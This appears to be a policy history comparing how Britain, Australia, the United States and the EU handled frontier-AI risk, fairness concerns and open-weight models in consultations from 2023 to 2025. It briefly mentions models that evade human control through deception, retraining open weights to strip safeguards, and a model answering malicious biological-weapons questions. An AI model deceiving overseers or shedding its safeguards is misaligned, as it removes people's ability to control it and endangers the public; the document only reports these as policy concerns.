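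Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no "strong existential risk" from large language models. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, agreed that such models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence, but called them a piece of the puzzle. They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which Russell thought a system would need to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not be certain that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve this problem. The two men disagreed less than their remarks suggest, because Blunsom was talking about one kind of model and Russell about where the whole field might go.

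They also heard a dispute about priorities. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the taskforce, wanted government to deal with national security risks before turning to opportunities. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton and another witness from 2017, thought safety was important but said that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks and were neglecting skills, adoption and support for disrupted industries. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, blamed big technology firms for the summit's narrow agenda. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, was among those who thought existential risk distracted from more immediate problems.

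There was much less disagreement about how poorly the risks could be measured. Russell considered existing security methods ineffective because developers added them after building the system. John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems at York, said that the fault analysis used in civil aviation was not yet possible for language models. OpenAI described the measurement of risks from frontier systems as "nascent", and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe.

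### A "non-zero likelihood"

The peers borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, on which "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They expected the security harms of the next three years, such as cheaper fraud and disinformation, to fall well below that level. They described three ways a model might cause a catastrophe. It might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, power far more destructive cyberattacks, or fail inside critical infrastructure. They thought none of these was likely within three years but could not rule them out, and they called the lack of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot".

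The register's scale has no level for human extinction, so the peers dealt with existential risk separately. They found a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of it. They were almost certain it would not materialise within three years and thought it highly likely that it would not within ten. In the executive summary, however, they called such concerns "exaggerated" and said these must not distract policymakers.

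The finding of a non-zero chance does not fully support the summary's description of the concern as exaggerated. That chance could be one in ten or one in a billion, and the difference matters greatly when the harm is so large. The peers cited an estimate of more than 7 billion deaths for an extinction caused by a biological agent. If the chance were one in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration, the expected toll would be about 70,000 deaths, 70 times the register's threshold for a catastrophe. The peers could have replied that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and that ministers should consider what extra attention would achieve as well as expected deaths. These are serious arguments about priorities, but people can accept them without thinking the concern is exaggerated.

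### Why the peers asked for more attention to opportunity

The main argument was that Britain could not lead on safety without an industry of its own. Moez Draief of the AI company Mozilla.ai told the committee that building commercial models teaches people many of the skills needed for safety work. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards if it did not develop as a centre for the technology. The peers also worried that researchers would leave for better offers abroad and that the country would come to depend on a few foreign firms. They asked ministers for "a more positive vision" and a return to the aims of the 2021 strategy and the white paper.

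This argument is strongest for safety that depends on expert staff. It gives less reason to think that more commercial activity reduces the risks Russell described, since faster development might bring them closer. The peers also wanted more deliberate work on near-term harms, including discrimination, and wanted ethicists and social scientists among the AI Safety Institute's advisers.

They still wanted the government to address catastrophic risk, and asked for the institute to publish an assessment of the engineering routes to a catastrophe and their warning signs as an immediate priority. They also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because they thought it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The Lords AI committee of 2018 had made no similar recommendations.

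The government answered the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, four days after the peers published. The government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* has a section on new responsibilities for developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems", the phrase officials now used for roughly the same models. In *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, ministers made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build these systems. Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, another law firm's briefing, quotes their reason, that voluntary measures might become "incommensurate to the risk". But ministers did not introduce a bill. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, replied that moving too slowly was also dangerous and that the government's reasoning already supported targeted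 legislation.

### Australia starts from high-risk uses

Australia's discussion paper of 1 June 2023 contained 20 questions about gaps in the country's rules, as the law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) explains. Officials proposed three levels of risk, based on how severe and lasting a system's effects might be. Their examples of high risk were surgical robots and self-driving cars. General-purpose models with no fixed use did not fit easily into this scheme, although one question was about how to deal with them.

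Ministers seemed to have little sympathy for concerns about catastrophic risk. Alexander Saeri, who helped organise submissions on AI safety, recalled that Ed Husic, the industry minister, had dismissed them in a newspaper article in June. He said a senior adviser told a public meeting in August that regulating advanced AI was like the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Saeri had argued for the other side, so his account is not neutral.

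The law firm HSF Kramer counted 448 of the 510 submissions as published by the department, while another count found 447. The Australian Government reported that just over a fifth of submissions came from individuals, but researchers who counted the published ones put the share at 36%. Perhaps the two classified people who mentioned an employer differently.

### Existential risk, frontier models and bias

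Good Ancestors Policy, which describes itself as a charity "dedicated to reducing existential risk", thought officials might be disregarding catastrophe in pursuit of economic benefit. Its *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) asked the government to acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks, including "rogue AIs", join international agreements and set up an Australian AI laboratory for safety work. It also asked for action on bias and misinformation, and for laws to hold people accountable for harm done by AI.

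The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group, made a more technical case in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), criticising the discussion paper for not acknowledging the new risks of frontier models. The institute took its definition of these models from *Frontier AI Regulation*, published only weeks earlier. It separated the risks of using AI in a particular setting, which it wanted existing regulators to handle, from the risks of developing it. It argued that as developers add computing power, models acquire abilities that nobody designed or can predict. Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. The institute therefore wanted developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must.

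Their premise about unpredictable abilities was contested, as the British officials noted that autumn. Also, if testing can never show that a dangerous ability is absent, no developer could prove that a model poses no danger, and a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban. McCalman and colleagues did not want a ban on all frontier models, so regulators would have had to decide how much evidence was enough.

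Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) wrote *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which brings together researchers from nine universities. They wrote mostly about bias, weak enforcement and the nearly one in four Australians whom they classed as digitally excluded. They opposed rules that apply only to AI because these would miss cases like Robodebt, a government scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts using simple, decades-old automation. They also doubted that a "human in the loop" reliably makes decisions better. On frontier models they referred officials to the Gradient Institute. Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino worked on both the ADM+S and Gradient Institute submissions, so the fairness framing and the frontier claim came partly from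 the same people. Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, written for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, started from human rights and was closer to ADM+S's main concerns.

Most of the industry submissions that HSF Kramer sampled supported rules based on risk. National Australia Bank preferred existing law, with new rules only to close specific gaps. The software company Atlassian suggested a "traffic-light" system that would give priority to present and imminent harms. OpenAI recommended registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models, as it had to NTIA in June. HSF Kramer had made its own submission and covered only a sample of the others, so its summary indicates the range of company views but not how common each was.

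### Seventy organised submissions

Good Ancestors Policy and local organisers held workshops online and in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere for people interested in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers explained the consultation, offered evidence and policy ideas from shared databases, and helped people write their own submissions. By mid-July about 50 people had attended, according to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on the movement's forum. About 70% of them said they would have been unlikely to write a submission without the workshop. A group called Australians for AI Safety also sent Husic an open letter signed by AI experts.

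Saeri later put the number of organised submissions at more than 70, about one in seven of the total. If all their writers replied as individuals, they made up roughly two-thirds of the individual respondents in the government's figures. In 2017, about 1% of submissions to the Lords AI committee were known to have raised catastrophic risk. Organisation probably explains much of the difference.

The workshops were not improper, since trade associations also help their members respond to consultations. But the 70 submissions drew partly on the same material and came from people who already shared a concern, so they are weak evidence of Australian opinion in general. They do show that a small community cared enough to write.

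### "Frontier" in the interim response

The Australian Government published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) on 17 January. It concluded that existing rules did not sufficiently address the risks from high-risk uses of AI and from frontier models, and it recognised a need to consider specific obligations for people who develop, deploy or use "frontier or general-purpose models". According to the Gradient Institute, the earlier discussion paper had no such category.

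The officials said they drew their conclusions from both submissions and global discussions, such as the Bletchley summit, and their wording supports this. They reported that submissions had identified risks from "highly capable and potentially dangerous frontier models", a phrase close to the Gradient Institute's. When they promised to act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, they wrote of "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI".

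Weatherall and colleagues had written that AI in general could cause harm "on a scale and at a speed not previously possible", and used the point to argue for rules that apply before harm occurs. The officials used the same phrase about frontier and generative models. They also drew on the centre's diagram of harms, and Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, announced the citation on the centre's website. Researchers who had written mainly about bias and enforcement therefore supplied part of the official description of frontier risk.

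The officials wrote that "many" submissions supported early rules for frontier models, but gave no number. Some of these were probably among the organised 70. Saeri hoped that the community's work had also influenced Australia's decision to sign the declaration in November, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The new category brought few immediate duties. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic described the government's response as aimed at high-risk settings. Officials promised a voluntary safety standard, a temporary expert group and more consultation on mandatory guardrails. For frontier models, they relied mainly on cooperation with other countries because overseas companies were building them.

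### The two countries compared

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in 2023 | Five principles for existing regulators | Three levels of risk, based on impact |
| Likely source of the frontier language | The 2021 strategy, contact with companies, and experts whom officials consulted | Submissions and the Bletchley Declaration |
| New institution | AI Safety Institute | Temporary expert group |
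| Position by February 2024 | A case for binding duties on a few developers, but no bill | A need to consider specific obligations |

Submissions mattered more in Australia, where officials began without the category of frontier AI and had reason to look for it in the submissions. In Britain, home to Google DeepMind, ministers could meet developers directly and did so before their consultation closed. Even in Australia, it is unclear from the evidence how much of the effect came from the submissions and how much from the summit, because officials read the submissions while preparing for the summit. Australian officials went further later in 2024, when their next consultation paper acknowledged both catastrophic harm and loss of control, according to Good Ancestors Policy's *Mandatory Guardrails*.

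## 2024: disputes over open models, mandatory guardrails and which risks come first

Once governments had adopted the word "frontier", critics of frontier-risk language had official documents to dispute. Rights groups and many academics complained that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms AI was already causing. Developers of open-weight models and their investors called the fears speculative and expected them to lead to restrictions on open models. Industry bodies warned that strict rules would drive investment away. In 2024 these arguments fed into three consultations: an American one on open-weight models, an Australian one on mandatory guardrails and a European one on general-purpose models.

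### The charge of distraction

The complaint became much louder in 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its description of such narratives as fearmongering and "not constructive".

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed the harms they thought regulators should study instead, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues, whose article is the subject of University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, thought that predictions of disaster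 also drew attention away from AI's benefits. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of this debate describes the harms facing the global South well, and gives the example of misinformation that was already spreading in Kenya before large language models.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step of the claim that talk of existential risk leads to neglect of present harms. In one version of the claim, such talk increases hype and investment, which then leave less room for addressing present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result, and companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

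Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that much of the dispute comes from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. People who think it is a real prospect want officials to spend time on it, while those who think the chance is negligible consider even one hearing on loss of control a waste of time, whether or not it shortens the hearings on bias. Evidence about whether one risk draws attention away from another can't settle that part of the dispute.

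Bristow and colleagues also found that both groups want robust rules, support many of the same proposals and do not trust technology companies to regulate themselves.

### Testing the charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether alarming news about AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as an existential risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

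The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked in this form | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked in this form | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
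| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The researchers corrected their significance tests for the number of hypotheses, since they had registered 69 in advance and some would have looked true by chance. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

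The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the distraction charge. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not repeat it. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so an effect among British people remains possible.

These experiments, though good evidence about newspaper readers, are weak evidence about governments. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every risk as serious, but a minister with one bill to introduce or a committee with a fixed number of hearings has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

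In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied people who were trying to influence policy. They searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided up the articles and coded a risk only if it was part of an article's core argument. They classed a risk as long-term if it was hypothetical or existential.

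| Main argument | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | 11 | 15% |
| Short-term risk | 31 | 42% |
| No risk | 32 | 43% |

In the Swedish press, articles about short-term risk increased most after the release of ChatGPT, while those about long-term risk increased only modestly. Critics who say that debate about extinction distracts from present harms would expect the opposite, though nobody knows how many articles on bias editors would have printed without that debate. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, one mathematician wrote four, and politicians and NGOs wrote none. Some of the published totals by type of author do not add up, so smaller differences between groups are unreliable.

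The Swedish numbers are weak evidence about submissions. Editors choose which opinion articles to print, while anyone can respond to a consultation, and an organised group can send in 70 submissions, as one did in Australia. Because the coders divided the articles, Bruinsma and colleagues also have no measure of how often two readers would have agreed. A direct test would be to follow the same organisations through several consultations and check whether they wrote less about fairness as they wrote more about catastrophe.

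Some evidence about governments supports the charge of distraction. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. In the same months that it built up its frontier taskforce, Britain also closed two bodies that had worked on adoption and data ethics. In the United States, however, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Attention to catastrophe seems to have displaced other work in Britain but not in the United States, and any general claim about distraction would have to explain both cases.

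### The quarrel over the word "frontier"

Critics also objected to the word "frontier". Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) recalls the land grabs and gold rushes of American history, and warns that the idea of territory up for grabs has been used to justify imperialism and exploitation.

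The term "frontier AI" has less sinister origins than its critics imply. The blog Making Science Public (2023) searched a database of academic articles for the phrase and found only nine. In the earliest, from 2019, Chinese researchers used it for advanced work in medicine and wanted ethical guidelines for that work.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the talk of a historic turning point with what governments produced, which was mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. This criticism is awkward for both sides, because people who fear catastrophe also think those measures are inadequate.

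The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that terms matter in practice because they affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. A government can easily drop the "frontier" metaphor, and British ministers had largely done so by February 2024, when they wrote of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems". The category itself is a bigger problem for people concerned with fairness, because rules for the most capable models of the day follow the leading companies' next products and leave out older and simpler systems. Such rules would not have covered Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts.

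### NTIA asks about open models

Biden's order told NTIA to consult on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. NTIA (2024) opened the consultation on 21 February. It asked about frontier risk directly, whereas in 2023 companies had to raise the subject in their answers to questions about audits.

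The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, did not accept the official term and wrote of "so-called 'dual-use' foundation models" (CDT, 2024).

Publishing a model's weights matters because the developer can't take them back. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

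The main requests for limits came from safety groups. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) emphasised the potential for catastrophe from systems that might surpass people.

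A much larger and more varied group defended open models. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of the comments. Meta argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially those from AI companies seeking protection from competition. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, called restrictions costly and of little benefit.

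Some fairness advocates also supported open models. EPIC thought that open weights could allow more independent evaluation and more competition. *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, an analysis in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress backed open models because of their benefits for civil rights, equity and transparency. A year earlier, rights groups and Anthropic had both wanted compulsory checks, but on open weights the rights groups had more in common with venture capitalists.

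The newsletter's writer, who had also sent NTIA a comment, put all the comments into Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both produced estimates that about 80% favoured open models. The writer's own impression was nearer 70%, and nobody checked by hand. Some of those counted as supporters still favoured limits, such as keeping the best models closed at first and opening them later. Individuals wrote about three-quarters of the comments, by Aaronson and Moreno's count, so the percentage mostly reflects individuals' views.

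Hyperdimensional also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support restrictions on open models. This counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument, since open models compete with the companies' products and the consultation was an official opportunity to ask for limits on those models.

### Is the fear speculative?

Opponents of limits mostly asked for evidence. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted NTIA to rely on sound science rather than unsubstantiated concerns. Stanford and Princeton researchers proposed that officials assess marginal risk, the extra danger open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Restricting an open model achieves little if it only provides information people could find in a library.

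MIRI conceded that current systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks. But it argued that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards, and that release is irreversible. A government that waits for proof of danger may therefore get it only after the weights are on thousands of computers.

This is a good reply to the demand for proof, but like the Gradient Institute's 2023 proposal in Australia, it doesn't show where to draw a line.

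Marginal risk also has a weakness, because the baseline rises as riskier open models become available. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials restrict a model only if it is more than 15% riskier than the open models already available, and that each generation is 10% riskier than the last. No model is ever restricted, but after ten generations the risk is about 2.6 times the starting level. Officials can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit on risk.

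### Would rules drive investment away?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024) told NTIA that restrictions on open models would slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive, and would not be effective against the risks. It compared the proposals to past disputes over encryption. In Britain, the Lords had made a related argument that opportunity deserved more attention.

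Some critics of frontier-risk language say that it attracts investment by making AI sound powerful, while industry bodies say that it deters investment by encouraging rules. Both could be true, since frightening language can advertise a product while the resulting rules make it more expensive. But evidence about the effect of the language doesn't establish the effect of the rules, and the cost of a rule depends heavily on how many developers it covers.

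NTIA accepted that restrictions might push money and talent to more permissive countries, but said targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones. People who want rules only for the most capable models usually make the same argument in reply to this concern.

### What NTIA advised

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, is based largely on the comments and on meetings with experts. It counts 332 comments, six more than Aaronson and Moreno found, while the Open Source Initiative gives 362.

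NTIA considered restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, or promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. It recommended that officials collect evidence, set thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also recommended measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, because closed models can give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

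NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test but acknowledged its main drawback, which is that evidence justifying restrictions might arise only after models with dangerous abilities had been released. That is close to MIRI's argument, but NTIA used it to argue for better monitoring rather than for limiting releases in advance.

Loss of control received much less attention than misuse. It was the third example in the official definition, but NTIA's section on public safety considered only two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. NTIA stated that no model of the time gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did.

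NTIA still covered fairness. It gave six pages each to public safety and to societal risks and benefits, and four each to geopolitics and competition. It also pointed out that people were making sexual images of children and non-consenting adults with models far too small to count as dual-use. A rule aimed only at the largest models would not have addressed this harm.

The outcome mostly reflected the emphasis on innovation. NTIA (2024) announced it under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", which is more enthusiastic than the findings. Nick Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge welcomed the result because openness had also produced "critical accountability insights".

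A few respondents combined the concerns. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted the government to set risk thresholds and match safeguards to test results, but it also worried that excessive restriction would concentrate the market and weaken transparency and accountability. *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), from the academics of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, favoured openness but allowed for access controls on safety grounds.

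### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024, after its interim response, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A system could count as high-risk because of its foreseeable use, or because it was a general-purpose model whose uses nobody could fully predict. The second category covered frontier models, which had no category in the 2023 discussion paper.

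In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the think tank Per Capita was mainly concerned that the rules serve most Australians and not just large technology companies. It asked for an AI Act covering the whole economy, an AI commissioner to enforce it, and explicit lists of high-, medium- and low-risk activities.

A list of high-risk activities would make the law easier to follow and stop a company from arguing that its hiring software was low-risk. But such a list does not cover a model with no specific use, as the EU had found with GPT-3. Per Capita came closest to raising this problem when it asked how the rules would apply to models already on the market that developers kept updating.

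Good Ancestors Policy, which had already linked the two kinds of concern in its 2023 submission, credited the new paper with acknowledging catastrophic harm and loss of control.

The innovation framing eventually prevailed. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan set aside the idea of separate mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. The frontier-risk side did gain an AI safety institute, which ministers had announced a week earlier.

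### Europe writes "systemic risk" into law

The EU's AI Act, in force from August 2024, applies its strictest duties on general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk", rather than using the terms "frontier" or "catastrophic". The definition covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that stem from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds.

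The Act's preamble covers both camps' concerns under "systemic risk", listing problems of control and self-replicating models alongside harmful bias and discrimination. A word search for the phrase therefore can't separate a submission about runaway AI from one about racist software, and both may be using it correctly in legal terms.

The Commission's new AI Office consulted between July and September 2024 on a code of practice that would tell developers how to comply with the AI Act. It received about 430 submissions, and nearly a thousand participants then joined the drafting, led by independent experts. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk and one with transparency and copyright. Systemic risk had more groups because the Act puts more duties on models with systemic risk, though the split resembles Bletchley's division of roundtables.

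The dispute over fairness was about what counted as a systemic risk. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination, along with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Rights groups objected that this made protection from discrimination optional. They wanted discrimination to count as one of the dangers of the most capable models, and did not call frontier risk a distraction. This was as close as any of the three consultations came to combining the arguments about fairness and frontier risk.

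The final code of July 2025 requires developers of these models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. The compulsory list thus favours frontier-risk language over the fairness framing, which has less weight in the code.

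Supporters of open models won less in Brussels than in Washington. The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation requirements, but not those that pose systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it.

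## 2025: the US AI Action Plan and the turn to competition and national security

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the requirement that developers report very large training runs. Three days later he ordered officials to write an action plan for American leadership in AI, and on 6 February the White House asked the public what it should include. OpenAI, which had supported licences in 2023, now asked for protection from state laws. Anthropic still asked for testing, but presented it as a matter of national security.

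### What officials asked for

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) stated the plan's aims before inviting views. It said the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. It also said Biden's order had imposed such requirements.

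The request had no numbered questions. Officials listed 19 topics, including chips, data centres, energy, open-source development, export controls and "risks, regulation and governance", and invited comments on any other relevant policy. The list did not include discrimination, civil rights or catastrophic risk. In 2023 NTIA had not asked about catastrophic risk either, but it had named avoiding discrimination as one goal of accountability.

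The word "bias" had also acquired an official meaning. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", where "bias" meant political slant. A rights group that wrote in about bias in hiring software was therefore using the same word for a different problem.

Respondents could still raise any topic in up to 15 pages, but some arguments were now easier to make. A company that wanted faster permits for power lines could quote the officials' aims, while anyone who wanted compulsory reporting of training runs had to ask the president to restore a rule he had just revoked.

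Some companies clearly wrote with the administration in mind. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a sentence from the president's order, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes another line from that speech, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Officials removed duplicates before publishing the 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, a web page of NITRD, the federal office that collected them. If many people sent in the same campaign letter, the published total understates how many took part.

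### Six submissions compared

The big developers agreed that the country needed more electricity for AI and that government should use AI more, but they disagreed about state laws, testing, export controls and open models. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) and *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* (PYMNTS) compare several of the submissions. In the table, a dash means the subject was not among the organisation's main requests. Federal pre-emption means national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

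| | State laws | Testing of frontier models | Export controls | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pre-empt them for companies in a voluntary federal scheme | Voluntary | Keep the existing tiers but put more countries in the top one | Wants both open and closed models |
| Anthropic | — | Build federal capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Tighten them | Restrict exports of certain model weights |
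| Google | Pre-empt those on frontier models | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the results | Reduce the burden on cloud companies | — |
| Meta | Pre-empt them | — | None on open models | Its main theme |
| Microsoft | — | Fund NIST properly | Put more countries in the top tier and enforce the rules better | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | No burdensome rules on model development | — | Support them |

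OpenAI cited a count of 781 state AI bills that year and proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", for example by letting officials test their models. In return, companies would gain classified intelligence about threats, easier government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Meyer points out that most leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden.

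Andreessen Horowitz had a different reason for wanting to limit the states. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built, just as it forbids using a computer to hurt people but doesn't dictate how to build one. This works well for fraud, where courts can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but badly for an attack that kills thousands, because no developer or criminal could pay for the damage. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, whose Harvard study covers the whole consultation, similarly note that lawsuits come after the harm has happened, and that there may be harms a society would rather prevent.

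Google (2025) had the most developed international proposal on testing. It wanted a developer's home government to assess models with "national security-critical capabilities" and other countries to accept the result. This would save companies from repeating similar tests in every market. But other governments would have to trust American tests, and Google wanted those tests to be voluntary.

The dispute over exports was mostly about the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those in the middle tier could buy. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic thought the rule too loose, because buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic also wanted to stop sales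 to China of the H20, a weaker chip that is good at running trained models.

These positions fit the companies' commercial interests quite well. Google and Microsoft sold cloud computing abroad, and Meta gave its models away. Anthropic sold neither chips nor cloud services, so tighter controls would have cost it little directly and slowed its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's argument could still be right, but its support for export controls is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a request for rules that would bind Anthropic itself.

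### One Chinese model, several conclusions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that OpenAI judged "at best on par with several US models". Most of these submissions cited R1 as evidence, but in support of quite different policies.

OpenAI concluded that America's lead was narrow, so the government should pre-empt state laws and let companies train on copyrighted work. Otherwise, it wrote, the race was "effectively over". Meta argued that R1 showed controls on open models would leave China to set the world's standards. Andreessen Horowitz took R1 as a warning against putting anything ahead of competitiveness. Anthropic had tested R1 and reported that it answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test foreign and American models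 quickly.

Anthropic makes the most specific use of R1, because it reports a test that others could repeat. But Anthropic acknowledged that R1 had no direct national security-relevant capabilities, so the example shows weak safeguards rather than a present danger. Platformer observes that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for their policies before DeepSeek became well known, so R1 seems to have given them a better argument for what they already wanted.

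### What changed since 2023

OpenAI's position changed the most. In 2023 it had supported licences for future models, but in 2025 it wanted a voluntary scheme and relief from state regulation. It cited California's SB 1047 as an example of the state rules it wanted to pre-empt. Governor Newsom had vetoed that 2024 bill, which would have made developers of very large models write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harm. The bill's thresholds were 10²⁶ operations, which Anthropic had proposed in 2023, and a training cost of $100 million.

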